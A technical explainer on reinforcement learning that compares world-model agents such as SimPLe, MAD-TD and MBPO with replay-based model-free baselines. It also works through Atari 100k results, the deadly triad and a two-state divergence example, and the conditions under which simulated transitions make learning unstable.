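*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes that the model is generally the easiest to represent, followed by the optimal policy and then the optimal value function. But it is easy to construct a case where the model is harder to represent than the value function. Suppose a robot watches a street through a camera and has to press a button whenever a small lamp is green. The robot has no effect on the lamp, and the people, cars and trees in view have no effect on the reward. A full model would still have to predict everything in view, while the value function only has to give the value of pressing or waiting for each colour of the lamp.

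A world model that predicts the whole picture has a far harder task. If the lamp covers 4 by 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 colour picture, it accounts for only 48 of the 12,288 numbers. If errors are similar across the picture, predicting the lamp perfectly reduces the total error no more than predicting the background 0.4% better. The model could therefore predict traffic very well and still get the lamp wrong. A value network also has to find the lamp among the pixels, but its training target depends only on the lamp.

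This does not contradict Young and colleagues' theorem. Their idealised learner keeps every model that fits the data, and all models that agree about the lamp lead to the same values, whereas a real agent trains one network, or a few, with limited capacity and data.

One solution is to predict only what matters for reward. MuZero, a planning agent from DeepMind, trains its model to predict rewards, values and actions instead of future observations. Young and colleagues doubt that this approach gets the full benefit of learning a model, because it gives up some of the information that makes a model useful. In the combination lock, this training would not require the model to predict where the 2s appear, even though the 2s reveal the answer.

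## Atari in 2019: a learned simulator against stored experience

Atari games are a much harder test for a world model than mazes and switches, because the agent sees only the screen. In 2018, a survey of Atari research found no clear demonstration of successful planning with a learned model. In March 2019, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* presented SimPLe (Simulated Policy Learning), an agent that learned many games from about two hours of play. Later that year, two replies showed that an existing model-free agent could do about as well if it learned more often from stored experience.

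### The Atari 100k benchmark

The SimPLe experiments became the Atari 100k benchmark, which limits an agent to 100,000 steps per game. Each step lasts four frames, so the limit comes to 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play at 60 frames per second. The standard Atari test allows 500 times as many frames.

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

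normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play earns 307 points and a human 6,952, so an agent with 763 points has a normalized score of 0.07. In Krull, the two reference scores are 1,598 and 2,666, so an agent with 4,540 points has a normalized score of 2.76. That result adds more than 0.1 to an average over 26 games, which is why most papers report the median. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that an agent could score zero on almost half the games without changing the median.

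SimPLe's developers reported scores for 36 games and kept the 26 in which either SimPLe or their main baseline did better than random play after 100,000 steps. Korkmaz criticises this choice because it makes a now widely used benchmark favour games that suited those two agents.

### SimPLe: practising inside a video predictor

SimPLe's world model is a neural network with about 74 million parameters that predicts the next frame and the reward from the last four frames and an action. Four frames do not always determine the next one. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same after every cleared wave of opponents, whichever opponents come next. A network that outputs a single prediction tends to blur the possibilities together. SimPLe's model instead samples a string of bits and uses it to generate the frame, so the opponents look sharp even if they are not the ones that would appear in the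 real game.

The model can easily miss small objects. To reduce this, training ignores a pixel once the model gives the correct colour a probability above 97%, so the remaining training signal comes mostly from things that are hard to predict, such as the ball in Pong. Still, bullets tended to vanish from the predicted frames in Atlantis and Battle Zone.

Training works like this:

1. The agent plays 6,400 steps at random and stores them.
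2. The world model trains on all stored data.
3. PPO trains the policy inside the model. Each simulated rollout starts from a stored real state and lasts 50 steps. The last reward includes the critic's estimate of what would follow.
4. The agent plays another 6,400 real steps with the new policy and returns to step 2.

After 15 rounds, the agent has taken 102,400 environment steps and 15.2 million steps in the model, or about 150 simulated steps for each real one. PPO also trains on the real transitions, but they are so few that their effect is negligible.

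PPO can discard its data and collect more inside the simulator without using environment steps, but generating the new data takes computation. The simulator took about 32 milliseconds to predict a frame, while the real game took 0.4 milliseconds to run a step. At 32 milliseconds each, 15.2 million predictions take more than five days on one graphics processor.

Starting rollouts from real states was important. On Seaquest, 1,000-step rollouts that did not start from real states gave much worse results. Rollouts of 25 steps did about as well as those of 50, and those of 100 did slightly worse, probably because errors had more time to grow.

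The main baseline was Rainbow, which adds six improvements to DQN, including a replay buffer that samples surprising transitions more often. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed over twice as many steps to reach SimPLe's score. The largest difference was in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Cars keep knocking the chicken back, so random play almost never earns a point. SimPLe's model could learn from the rare successes, and the policy could then practise them, which made SimPLe more than ten times as data-efficient as Rainbow. But SimPLe did not succeed every time, and over five runs the final agent averaged 16.7 points with a standard deviation of 15.7.

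SimPLe's developers had tuned Rainbow for data efficiency, but only on Pong and for a million steps. With their settings, Rainbow started learning after 20,000 steps and then made one update every four steps, so a budget of 100,000 steps allowed only 20,000 updates.

### Two replies with a better-tuned Rainbow

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, gave Rainbow settings better suited to little data. Their version starts learning after 1,600 steps and makes an update at every step. It also uses 20-step returns instead of 3-step ones, which means that a target adds up 20 stored rewards before it relies on an estimate. A single update can therefore carry information about a reward back 20 steps instead of one. The network is smaller than the standard one and the learning rate is higher.

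Each update uses 32 stored transitions, for about 3.2 million replayed samples in total, roughly a fifth of the number SimPLe drew from its model. This Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and finished about 25% higher. It outscored SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games according to the paper's text, although the table of scores shows 16.

Kacper Kielak independently reached a similar conclusion in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*. His version of Rainbow still started learning only after 20,000 steps, but then made eight updates per step. It tied with SimPLe, winning 13 games and losing 13. In Freeway, previously the best case for the world model, it averaged 25 points. Training took less than a day on eight processor cores, while the full version of SimPLe took more than three weeks.

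By then, SimPLe had improved. For the final version of their paper, its developers had trained the world model five times as long as for the first version, which supplied the scores used by van Hasselt and colleagues. Their Rainbow also ties with SimPLe's final scores, with each ahead in 13 games. The medians below come from the published scores for each game, normalised with the human and random scores that van Hasselt and colleagues used.

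| Agent | Replayed or simulated samples | Median score | Games won against final SimPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, tuned on Pong | 0.6 million | 0.03 | 6 |
| SimPLe, first version | 15.2 million | 0.10 | |
| SimPLe, final version | 15.2 million | 0.13 | |
| Rainbow, van Hasselt and colleagues | 3.2 million | 0.16 | 13 |
| Rainbow, Kielak | 20.5 million | 0.20 | 13 |

(On these figures, van Hasselt and colleagues' lead over the first version of SimPLe is much larger than the 25% they report.)

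Better settings alone raised Rainbow's median about fivefold, which is more than the gap between the original baseline and SimPLe. However, the order of the last two rows is unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* compared 100 runs of each agent, and its results suggest that van Hasselt and colleagues' version may be better.

The overall tie also hides large differences between games. The final SimPLe beats both improved Rainbows on 11 games and loses to both on another 11. The two comparisons may agree partly by luck, since both use the same SimPLe runs, but a few of the gaps are very large. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, SimPLe averaged 12.8, against −19.3 and 1.3 for the two Rainbows. Pong was one of the games in which the world model could predict every pixel correctly, sometimes for 50 steps.

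Kielak attributes SimPLe's original advantage to the number of updates. If SimPLe had used DQN as its learner, with one update for every four real or simulated steps, it would have made 31.5 updates per environment step. Standard Rainbow makes 0.25 updates per step. He found the same problem in research on Episodic Backward Update, a model-free method that replays whole episodes from end to start. It beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games, but on only 14 when DQN updated at every step.

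Van Hasselt and colleagues tried a version of Rainbow that updated only every four steps but used four times as many stored transitions per update. It replayed the same amount of data as their main version but did significantly worse, which supports the idea that the number of updates matters.

These results show that an agent could reach SimPLe's overall level on Atari without a world model, but not that SimPLe's own model contributed nothing beyond extra updates. Testing that would require changing the amount of simulated practice, or replacing it with replay, while keeping the rest of SimPLe the same.

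### When replay is as good as a perfect model

Van Hasselt and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect replay to do well. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, moves to state s′, and stores this transition in its buffer. A world model that fits the agent's data perfectly would predict r and s′ for action a in state s, so the agent would make the same update whether it used the model or read the transition from the buffer. Replay is therefore equivalent to using a perfect model only for situations the agent has already experienced. A learned model with errors should do no better in those situations, and it takes more computation.

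An example with one feature shows why a linear model gives the same values as the data it was fitted to. Suppose an agent evaluates a fixed policy from a set of transitions, where each state has a feature x, the next state has feature x′, and the value estimate is wx. All sums below run over the data.

A model-based learner can fit two numbers by least squares, f to predict the next feature as fx and b to predict the reward as bx. This gives f = Σxx′ / Σx² and b = Σxr / Σx². According to the model, the value must satisfy wx = bx + γwfx, so

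w = b / (1 − γf) = Σxr / (Σx² − γΣxx′)

LSTD, the model-free method from linear control, instead looks for the w at which the errors in the value estimate, weighted by x, add up to zero:

Σx(r + γwx′ − wx) = 0

Solving this equation gives the same formula for w. Simple temporal difference updates also settle at this value if the agent replays the data often enough with small steps, because their average change to w is zero exactly when this sum is zero. The result is the same with many features.

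This result covers the evaluation of a fixed policy with linear functions. It does not extend straightforwardly to neural networks, or to control, where the agent also tries to improve its policy. Even the simpler argument about stored transitions applies only to actions the agent actually took. SimPLe's policy chooses actions in the model for 50 steps, so most of its simulated transitions have no counterpart in the buffer. Whether they help depends on how well the model generalises, and Young and colleagues later demonstrated a benefit from such generalisation in small environments.

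### Planning forward and backward

A buffer cannot replace a model for every purpose. To compare actions before its next move, an agent needs predictions for its current state, which it may never have visited. Even if the buffer contains that state, it usually holds the outcome of only one action there.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this use of a model in a grid world with four connected rooms. The agent learned a table of transitions and used it to search ahead to a fixed depth before each move. It estimated the values at the end of the search with Q-learning on real transitions. Deeper searches reduced the total steps the agent needed to complete 100 episodes.

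Model errors may do less harm here than in Dyna. If the model wrongly predicts a shortcut, the agent walks there, finds a wall and collects data that corrects the mistake. Dyna instead trains the agent on the imagined shortcut, so the error enters its value estimates.

They also compared two ways of using a model for training. In forward planning, as in Dyna, the agent starts from a real state, predicts the next one and updates the value of the real state. In backward planning, the agent starts from a real state, predicts a state and action that could have led to it, and updates the value of that predicted predecessor. If a poor model generates an impossible predecessor, the agent changes the value of a state it will never visit, which may do little harm.

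In the four rooms, backward planning learned faster than forward planning, but neither had a lasting advantage over replay when moves were deterministic. Backward planning kept up with replay at first and fell slightly behind later, while forward planning started slowly and reached replay's level after 2,000 episodes. When a fifth of all moves went in a random direction, forward planning never settled on the best policy, possibly because its model sampled the next state and the reward separately and so could pair a reward with the wrong state.

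A backward model's predictions depend on the policy, a weakness that forward models do not share. Suppose an agent can enter a doorway in a maze from the left or the right, and has come from the left nine times out of ten. The model will predict "left" with a probability of 90%. If the agent changes its route, this prediction becomes wrong even though the maze is the same.

*Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) later compared backward and forward planning by evaluating fixed policies in artificial chains of states. Backward planning did better when 500 states led through 50 others to 5, since what is learned about one outcome is then relevant to many earlier states. Forward planning did better when 5 states led to 500, because the value of each early state is then an average over many outcomes, which a forward model can calculate directly.

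*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies how planning with imagined states can spread bad value estimates. The agent may never have visited an imagined state, so its value estimate can be almost arbitrary. Forward planning copies this value into real states. One-step backward planning can also spread it if the agent imagines a predecessor of a predecessor, because it then updates the second predecessor toward the value of the first, which is also imagined.

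The alternative method also generates a chain of predecessor states, but it updates the value of each one towards the rewards along the chain plus the value of the real state at its end. With imperfect models, this method worked in an environment designed to show the problem, where three other versions of Dyna failed. The pattern was similar in three classic test problems. However, the experiments collected the model's training data with a fixed policy, which avoided the main weakness of backward models.

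### Rankings that change with the amount of data

SimPLe's developers compared it with Rainbow because Rainbow was among the best agents on the standard test of 200 million frames. Korkmaz argues that this is a poor way to choose a baseline, because rankings at 200 million frames do not carry over to 100,000 steps. She trained seven model-free agents at the smaller budget, with these normalised scores:

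| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network, the 2016 agent that DrQ builds on, estimates the value of a state and the advantage of each action separately, then adds them to get Q. The newer C51, QRDQN and IQN learn a probability distribution over returns instead of only the average. This approach led at 200 million frames, but at 100,000 steps the dueling network is ahead on the median and the 20th percentile, though not on the mean.

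Korkmaz explains the change in rankings with the bound introduced earlier, d/√N + √d·I, for d features, N episodes and a misfit of I. Suppose a large representation has 100 features and a misfit of 0.001, while a small one has 25 features and a misfit of 0.01:

| Episodes | Large representation | Small representation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.30 |
| 1 million | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.02 | 0.05 |

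The small representation has the better bound until about 3.5 million episodes. Her theorem shows that such reversals can occur for any large number of features d. For any small positive ε, there are misfit levels at which, with fewer than d^(2+ε) episodes, d^(1−ε/2) features give a better guarantee than d features, and with more than d^(2+4ε) episodes, they give a worse one. The advantage on each side grows as a power of d.

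The theorem compares worst cases over two families of problems, one for each representation, so it does not predict which of two agents will score higher on a particular game. To connect it to Atari, Korkmaz adds an argument about learning distributions. If two actions differ in average value by ε, an error of size ε in one action's distribution can be enough to reverse their order. C51, which assigns probabilities to k possible returns, needs on the order of k/ε² samples to make the error that small. This sample count is also a worst case, since errors in a distribution may partly cancel in its average.

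Separate evidence suggests that results depend on the amount of data. *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (2024) tested gradually removing connections from two data-efficient agents, including van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow. This made no difference on Atari 100k but clearly helped when training continued to 40 million frames.

All seven of Korkmaz's agents are variants of Q-learning without a world model, so her experiments affect claims about world models only through the choice of model-free baseline. The dueling network's median is higher than any in the earlier comparison between SimPLe and Rainbow. But she trained it with settings from DrQ, which was designed for small amounts of data, so the network design may not fully explain the higher median.

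## A two-state example of how learning from simulated transitions diverges

In familiar situations, an agent that uses a learned model to predict what follows from stored states can usually at best match replay. It can also do much worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that its value estimates can grow without limit, even in a problem with two states and no rewards.

### Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data

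Value learning can become unstable when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, all of which DQN uses. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call this combination the deadly triad in their textbook on reinforcement learning. Function approximation means that value estimates share parameters, as in a neural network, so updating the value of one state also changes the values of others.

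*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) discusses a small example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that shows how these factors interact. State 1 has the feature 1, state 2 has the feature 2, and the value estimate is a weight w times the feature. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. Suppose w is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the agent only updates state 1, which leads to state 2. The target for state 1 is 0.99 · 2 = 1.98, but its estimate is 1, so the update raises w. This raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much as the estimate for state 1, so the gap between state 1's target and its estimate widens. With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update.

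Removing any one of the three stops the divergence. If the values were stored in a table, updating state 1 would leave the value of state 2 unchanged. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return, which is 0. If the agent updated each state as often as its policy visits it, the updates to state 2 would pull w back down. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such on-policy learning converges with linear features.

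### The two-state example

A Dyna-style agent often takes start states from the replay buffer and next states from the model. In a real episode, each state the agent reaches is also the start of the next transition, so its value gets updated too. But a model can predict states that are rare or missing in the buffer. The agent then uses the values of those states as targets but seldom or never updates them.

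Van Hasselt and colleagues' example uses the same two features, zero rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. From either state, the next state is state 1 with probability p and state 2 otherwise. Let d be the share of updates that start from state 1. A transition from a state with feature x to one with feature x′ changes the weight by

α (0.99 w x′ − w x) x

where α is the step size. On average, x is 2 − d, x′ is 2 − p, and x² is d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 3d. The next state does not depend on the start state, so the average of x′x is (2 − p)(2 − d). An average update therefore multiplies w by

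1 + α [ 0.99 (2 − p)(2 − d) − (4 − 3d) ]

The weight grows whenever 0.99 (2 − p)(2 − d) exceeds 4 − 3d. The table shows how an initial weight of 1 changes with a step size of 0.1.

| Updates from state 1 (d) | Chance of moving to state 1 (p) | Change per update | Weight after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.7% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | +3.2% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −8.7% | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.8% | 6 |
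| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.3% | 0.28 |

Suppose the true p is 0.5, so that half of the states in a large buffer are state 1. Replaying real transitions shrinks the weight towards 0, as in the first row. If a learned model estimates p as 0.1, the weight grows 24-fold in 100 updates, and the agent values state 2 at 47 although there are no rewards. If the model instead estimates p as 0.9, the weight shrinks faster than it does with real transitions. For d = 0.5, the weight grows only if the model's p is below 0.32.

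The weight can diverge even when the model is accurate. With the true p of 0.5, the weight still grows once d exceeds about 0.68, which can happen by chance when the buffer is small. If the agent draws its start states from ten stored ones, the chance that at least seven of them are state 1 is 17%. With 50, the chance of exceeding the threshold is below 1%.

The weight can grow only when d and p differ. If they are equal, growth would require 0.99 (2 − d)² to exceed 4 − 3d. The left side is 0.99 times the square of the average feature, and the right side is the average of the squared feature. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so growth is impossible, whether or not p is correct.

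### The two propositions and their limits

Van Hasselt and colleagues state the general result as two propositions about temporal difference learning, where the agent moves each value estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

1. If the agent uniformly replays transitions from a buffer of full episodes, learning is stable.
2. If the agent uniformly replays states from the buffer and generates the transitions with a learned model, learning can diverge.

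With a single feature, the average update shrinks the weight if γΣxx′ is smaller than Σx², where the sums run over the transitions in the buffer. The product xx′ is never more than half of x² + x′². In full episodes, every next state is also the start of another transition, except for the terminal state, whose value is 0. Therefore Σx′² is at most Σx², and so is Σxx′. Because γ < 1, γΣxx′ is smaller than Σx², and a small enough step size guarantees convergence. With a model, the predicted next states need not be among the start states, so Σx′² can be larger than Σx².

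Both propositions assume linear features and a fixed prediction problem. In the first, the agent evaluates the mixture of past policies that filled the buffer. DQN and Rainbow instead bootstrap from the action they currently estimate to be best, which may differ from the one in the buffer. Rainbow's prioritised replay also violates the uniform sampling assumption. The stability result therefore does not cover the agents that matched SimPLe on Atari.

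The restriction to linear features may matter less than it seems. *AdamO* (2026) found that a linear stability analysis predicted the behaviour of two common model-free agents, TD3 and SAC, late in training. By then, their networks, policies and replay data change slowly enough for a linear approximation to work.

The second proposition shows only that divergence is possible. SimPLe, for example, was stable enough to learn many games. Even the full triad is often less destructive in neural networks than in small examples. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. Estimates often passed a million, but they usually came back below 100, and none became infinite. Runs with estimates above 100 tended to score worse,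 although some played well because their estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

These agents had no world model, so the experiment measures the risk from the triad alone. Prioritising surprising transitions more strongly makes the data more off-policy, and it raised the share of Q-learning runs with impossible values from 52% to 77%.

### False values at imagined states

Simulated transitions can also mislead an agent without causing divergence, by spreading the nearly arbitrary values of imagined states, which Aminmansour and colleagues call "hallucinated values". They tested this in Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid with border cells that no real move can reach. Their model was perfect except that it predicted moves into the border. All values started at 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal.

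With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a step into the border would appear to be worth 0.95, as much as the best move from a cell two moves away from the goal. Real experience can't correct the border cell's value, because the agent never reaches that cell. After 100,000 steps, the agents that updated the values of real states towards those of imagined states still gave high values to cells near the border and kept heading for it. They stored values in a table, so this failure does not require function approximation.

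An underestimate of an imagined state's value may be harder to correct than an overestimate, because the agent avoids the action that seems to lead to that state and never collects the data that would correct the model.

Borderworld was artificial, with a deliberate flaw and unhelpful starting values, but the problem also appeared with learned models in two of three standard tasks. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three forms of Dyna that can copy imagined values into real states did worse than Q-learning without a model. In Cartpole, two of these forms did better.

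Aminmansour and colleagues' multi-step backward planning avoids this problem. Another option is to filter the predictions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an evaluator to recognise predicted next states that the agent could not reach, and rejected updates towards them. This significantly improved a simple Dyna agent over 20 runs.

### Remedies for divergence

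Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest generating longer rollouts and also making updates from the states inside them. In the two-state example, with d = 0.5 and a model that estimates p as 0.1, half of the rollouts start in state 1, but only 10% of the later states are state 1. With four updates per rollout, the share of updates from state 1 falls to 0.2, which is low enough for the weight to shrink. With three, the share is 0.23 and the weight still grows. The drawback is that prediction errors grow over longer rollouts. Even when learning is stable, the agent only learns the values of the model's world, which may differ from those of the real one.

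Another remedy is to bootstrap less. With n-step returns, 0.99ⁿ replaces 0.99 in the growth condition, so with the same faulty model the weight shrinks once n reaches 14. In van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues' Atari experiments, impossible values occurred in 94% of Q-learning runs with one-step returns and 21% with ten-step returns. Full returns, which don't bootstrap, can't diverge in this way, but they are noisy.

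DQN agents usually take their targets from a target network, a copy of the value network refreshed only occasionally. This slows divergence in the two-state example but does not prevent it. If the agent trains on each copy until w settles, w grows by 13% with every refresh. On Atari, however, target networks helped considerably. Impossible values appeared in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, but in only about 10% with double Q-learning, which combines a target network with a correction for overestimation.

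The critic's design also affects whether learning diverges. Layer normalisation rescales the outputs of a hidden layer to a similar overall size for every input. This addresses a cause of the divergence in the example, where the feature of state 2 is twice as large as that of state 1. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights makes off-policy learning converge if the normalised layer is wide enough. The proof covers nonlinear networks but assumes bounded parameters, smooth activation functions and step sizes that gradually shrink.

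They tested this on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make temporal difference learning diverge. The combination stabilised learning, mostly because of the normalisation. A strong penalty alone can also stabilise learning, but it pulls all the weights towards zero. Even when learning converges, the values may be inaccurate.

Normalisation has also helped in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that it improved scores even for an agent that already used two critics and slowly changing targets. However, *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found that normalisation reduced the critic's divergence in MBPO without making the method reliably better than its model-free base.

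### MAD-TD: stabilising a critic with simulated data

Simulated data can also make learning more stable, because replay has a mismatch of its own. To update the value of a stored action, an agent that learns a policy uses the target

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the buffer, but a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. The agent may never have tried that action there. If the critic's value for it is too high, the error enters the target, and no stored transition corrects it. Training the policy makes this worse, because it shifts the policy toward actions with high critic values.

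*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the effect in a toy problem where SAC's replay buffer contained actions from only part of the available range. When the policy sampled more widely, the critic had to estimate values for actions it had no data on, and its estimates diverged.

In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) measured the problem by training TD3 on a task in which a simulated dog learns to walk. TD3 is a model-free agent that learns two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. This precaution can be essential at high replay ratios. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) found that values quickly diverged without it in experiments with a different agent.

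Voelcker and colleagues kept 5% of the transitions out of training. They regularly reset the simulator to the states in those transitions and took the current policy's action in each. The critic's errors were larger on the held-out transitions than on its training data, and larger still on the current policy's actions. Its overestimation grew as they raised the replay ratio from 1 to 8 and then 16.

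Their method, MAD-TD, adds a world model to TD3. It works as follows:

1. After each environment step, the agent updates its world model once. The model predicts the reward and a compressed representation of the next state.
2. The agent updates its critic and policy eight times, each time with a new batch of 512 transitions from the buffer.
3. In each batch, it replaces 5% of the transitions, or about 26, with simulated ones. These start from the same stored states but use the current policy's actions, and the model predicts one step ahead.
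4. When choosing a real action, the agent can also use the model to look one step ahead.

The main experiments used the dog and humanoid tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per task. To isolate the effect on the critic, Voelcker and colleagues first turned off the lookahead. As the replay ratio rose, performance on the dog tasks stagnated or fell without simulated data, but improved or stayed level with 5% simulated data. Most of the benefit came from stability, since higher replay ratios clearly improved the final result only on the running task.

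The paper also compares the full method, MAD-TD, with TD-MPC2, the planning agent its world model is based on, and BRO, a model-free agent built for high replay ratios. When each action lasted two simulator steps, MAD-TD scored well above both after a million steps and had a higher average after two million. When each action lasted one step, it was roughly level with them. BRO periodically resets its networks to stay stable, and it performed poorly without these resets. MAD-TD gained little from adding them.

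Further tests support the explanation that the simulated data corrects the values of untried actions. When the model simulated random actions instead of the current policy's, performance fell almost to the level of the agent without simulated data. SynthER, a method that generates extra data resembling the replay buffer, failed on most of these tasks, and its values diverged. Raising the share of simulated data above 5% brought no significant gain, and very large shares made performance worse, probably because the policy learned to exploit errors in the model.

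The two-state example shows why a small share of simulated data carries less risk. If 5% of the next states come from the faulty model with p = 0.1 and the rest are real, the average p falls only from 0.5 to 0.48. The faulty model would have to supply about 46% of the next states before the weight started to grow. But on humanoid-stand, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that even minimal simulated data severely hurt MBPO, which uses a different model and critic.

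MAD-TD corrects the mismatch in actions but not in states, because its simulated transitions start from states that older policies visited. This did not cause serious failures in the experiments, but it might in other environments. MAD-TD did worse than BRO on some simple tasks and learned more slowly where rewards were rare. The comparison agent without simulated data was not purely model-free, because training the world model also shaped the features its critic used. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of adding simulated transitions but do not measure everything the agent gained from learning a model.

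## MBPO: the same method succeeds in one benchmark and fails in another

Model-based policy optimization (MBPO), an older and widely used Dyna-style method, replaces 95% of each training batch with simulated transitions, compared with 5% for MAD-TD. In 2019, MBPO learned one simulated robot task with a tenth as much data as the model-free algorithm it builds on. On a second set of similar tasks, it often does no better than a random policy, but nobody reported this until 2024.

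### Soft actor-critic, the model-free base

MBPO trains its policy and critics with soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC trains the policy to act randomly as well as to earn a high return, by adding α H(π(· | s)) to the reward in each state s. The entropy H measures how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions, and the temperature α sets the weight of this term.

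Suppose three actions have Q values of 1, 0.9 and 0. The best policy under this objective makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 0.1, it picks the first action 73% of the time, the second 27% and the third almost never. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that look nearly as good as the best one, without wasting many steps on bad ones.

The critics learn from replayed transitions, with the target

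r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′) ]

The action a′ comes from the current policy, and the last term is the bonus for randomness. Like TD3, SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also adjusts α automatically to keep the policy's average randomness near a set level, which largely removes the need to tune α for each task.

SAC is a strong baseline. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja et al., 2018) reported that it learned considerably faster than PPO and was substantially more data-efficient than DDPG, an older off-policy agent whose policy always picks the same action in a given state.

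### How MBPO uses its model

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced MBPO in *When to Trust Your Model*. The steps below use the settings from a later version by Barkley and Fridovich-Keil:

1. The agent takes a real step with its current policy and stores the transition.
2. Every 250 steps, it retrains its world model on the stored transitions. The model is an ensemble of seven neural networks. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state and for the reward.
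3. After each real step, the agent draws 400 states from its replay buffer. In each one, the current policy chooses an action, and a randomly selected network predicts what happens next. These simulated transitions go into a second buffer.
4. SAC makes 20 updates. Each uses a batch of 256 transitions, about 243 of them simulated and 13 real.

The ensemble makes it harder for the policy to exploit a mistake in the model. Where data is scarce, the networks tend to make different mistakes, so an action that looks good only because of one network's error will look worse when another network makes the prediction.

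Here each rollout lasts one step. Janner and colleagues used longer rollouts on some tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, they gradually raised the length from 1 to 15 steps. Because rollouts start from stored states, even short ones can cover every part of a 1,000-step episode. Several earlier methods started rollouts at the beginning of an episode, so they needed much longer ones, and researchers often tested these methods on shortened tasks.

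### The return bound

Janner and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the return in the real environment can fall below the return the agent expects from its rollouts. For rollouts of k steps, the gap is at most

C(k) = 2 r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2) ε_π / (1 − γ) + k (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ) ]

Here r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy shift ε_π is the largest difference in any state between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the policy that collected the data. The model error ε_m is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of what happens next, averaged over the states the old policy visits.

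The first two terms add up to γᵏε_π / (1 − γ)² + 2ε_π / (1 − γ). Most of this gap arises because rollouts start in states that the old policy visited, which the new policy may not reach. A longer rollout gives the new policy more time to move to the states it would normally visit, so this part shrinks as k grows. The third term grows with k because every simulated step adds error.

Taken literally, the bound is tightest when the model is not used at all. Each extra model step reduces the first part by at most ε_π / (1 − γ) but increases the last term by at least twice that amount. The increase is this large because of the pessimistic assumption that a shift in the policy raises the model's error by 2ε_π.

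To check this assumption, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data and measured their errors on later policies. The errors did grow as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data. If ε_m′ is the model's error on the states that the new policy visits, the bound becomes

C(k) = 2 r_max [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ]

Now one more step helps as long as γᵏε_π exceeds ε_m′. With γ = 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model error is half the policy shift, 11 steps if it is 90% of the policy shift, and zero if the two are equal. Each further step helps less but adds the same model error, so an imperfect model is most useful for short rollouts.

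However, the bound is a very weak guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε_π is only 0.01, the bound on the gap is 200 without any rollouts, even though no return can exceed 100. With a model error of 0.009, the best rollout length reduces this bound only to 199. The case for short rollouts therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### The original results in Gym

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test environments, with five runs per task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time movement and a two-legged walker from 40 minutes. Its final performance was similar to that of the best model-free agents.

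Further tests on Hopper examined the role of the model:

- SAC without a model learned only slightly faster when it made as many updates per step as MBPO.
- One-step rollouts kept much of MBPO's advantage. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and 500-step predictions were too inaccurate to learn from.
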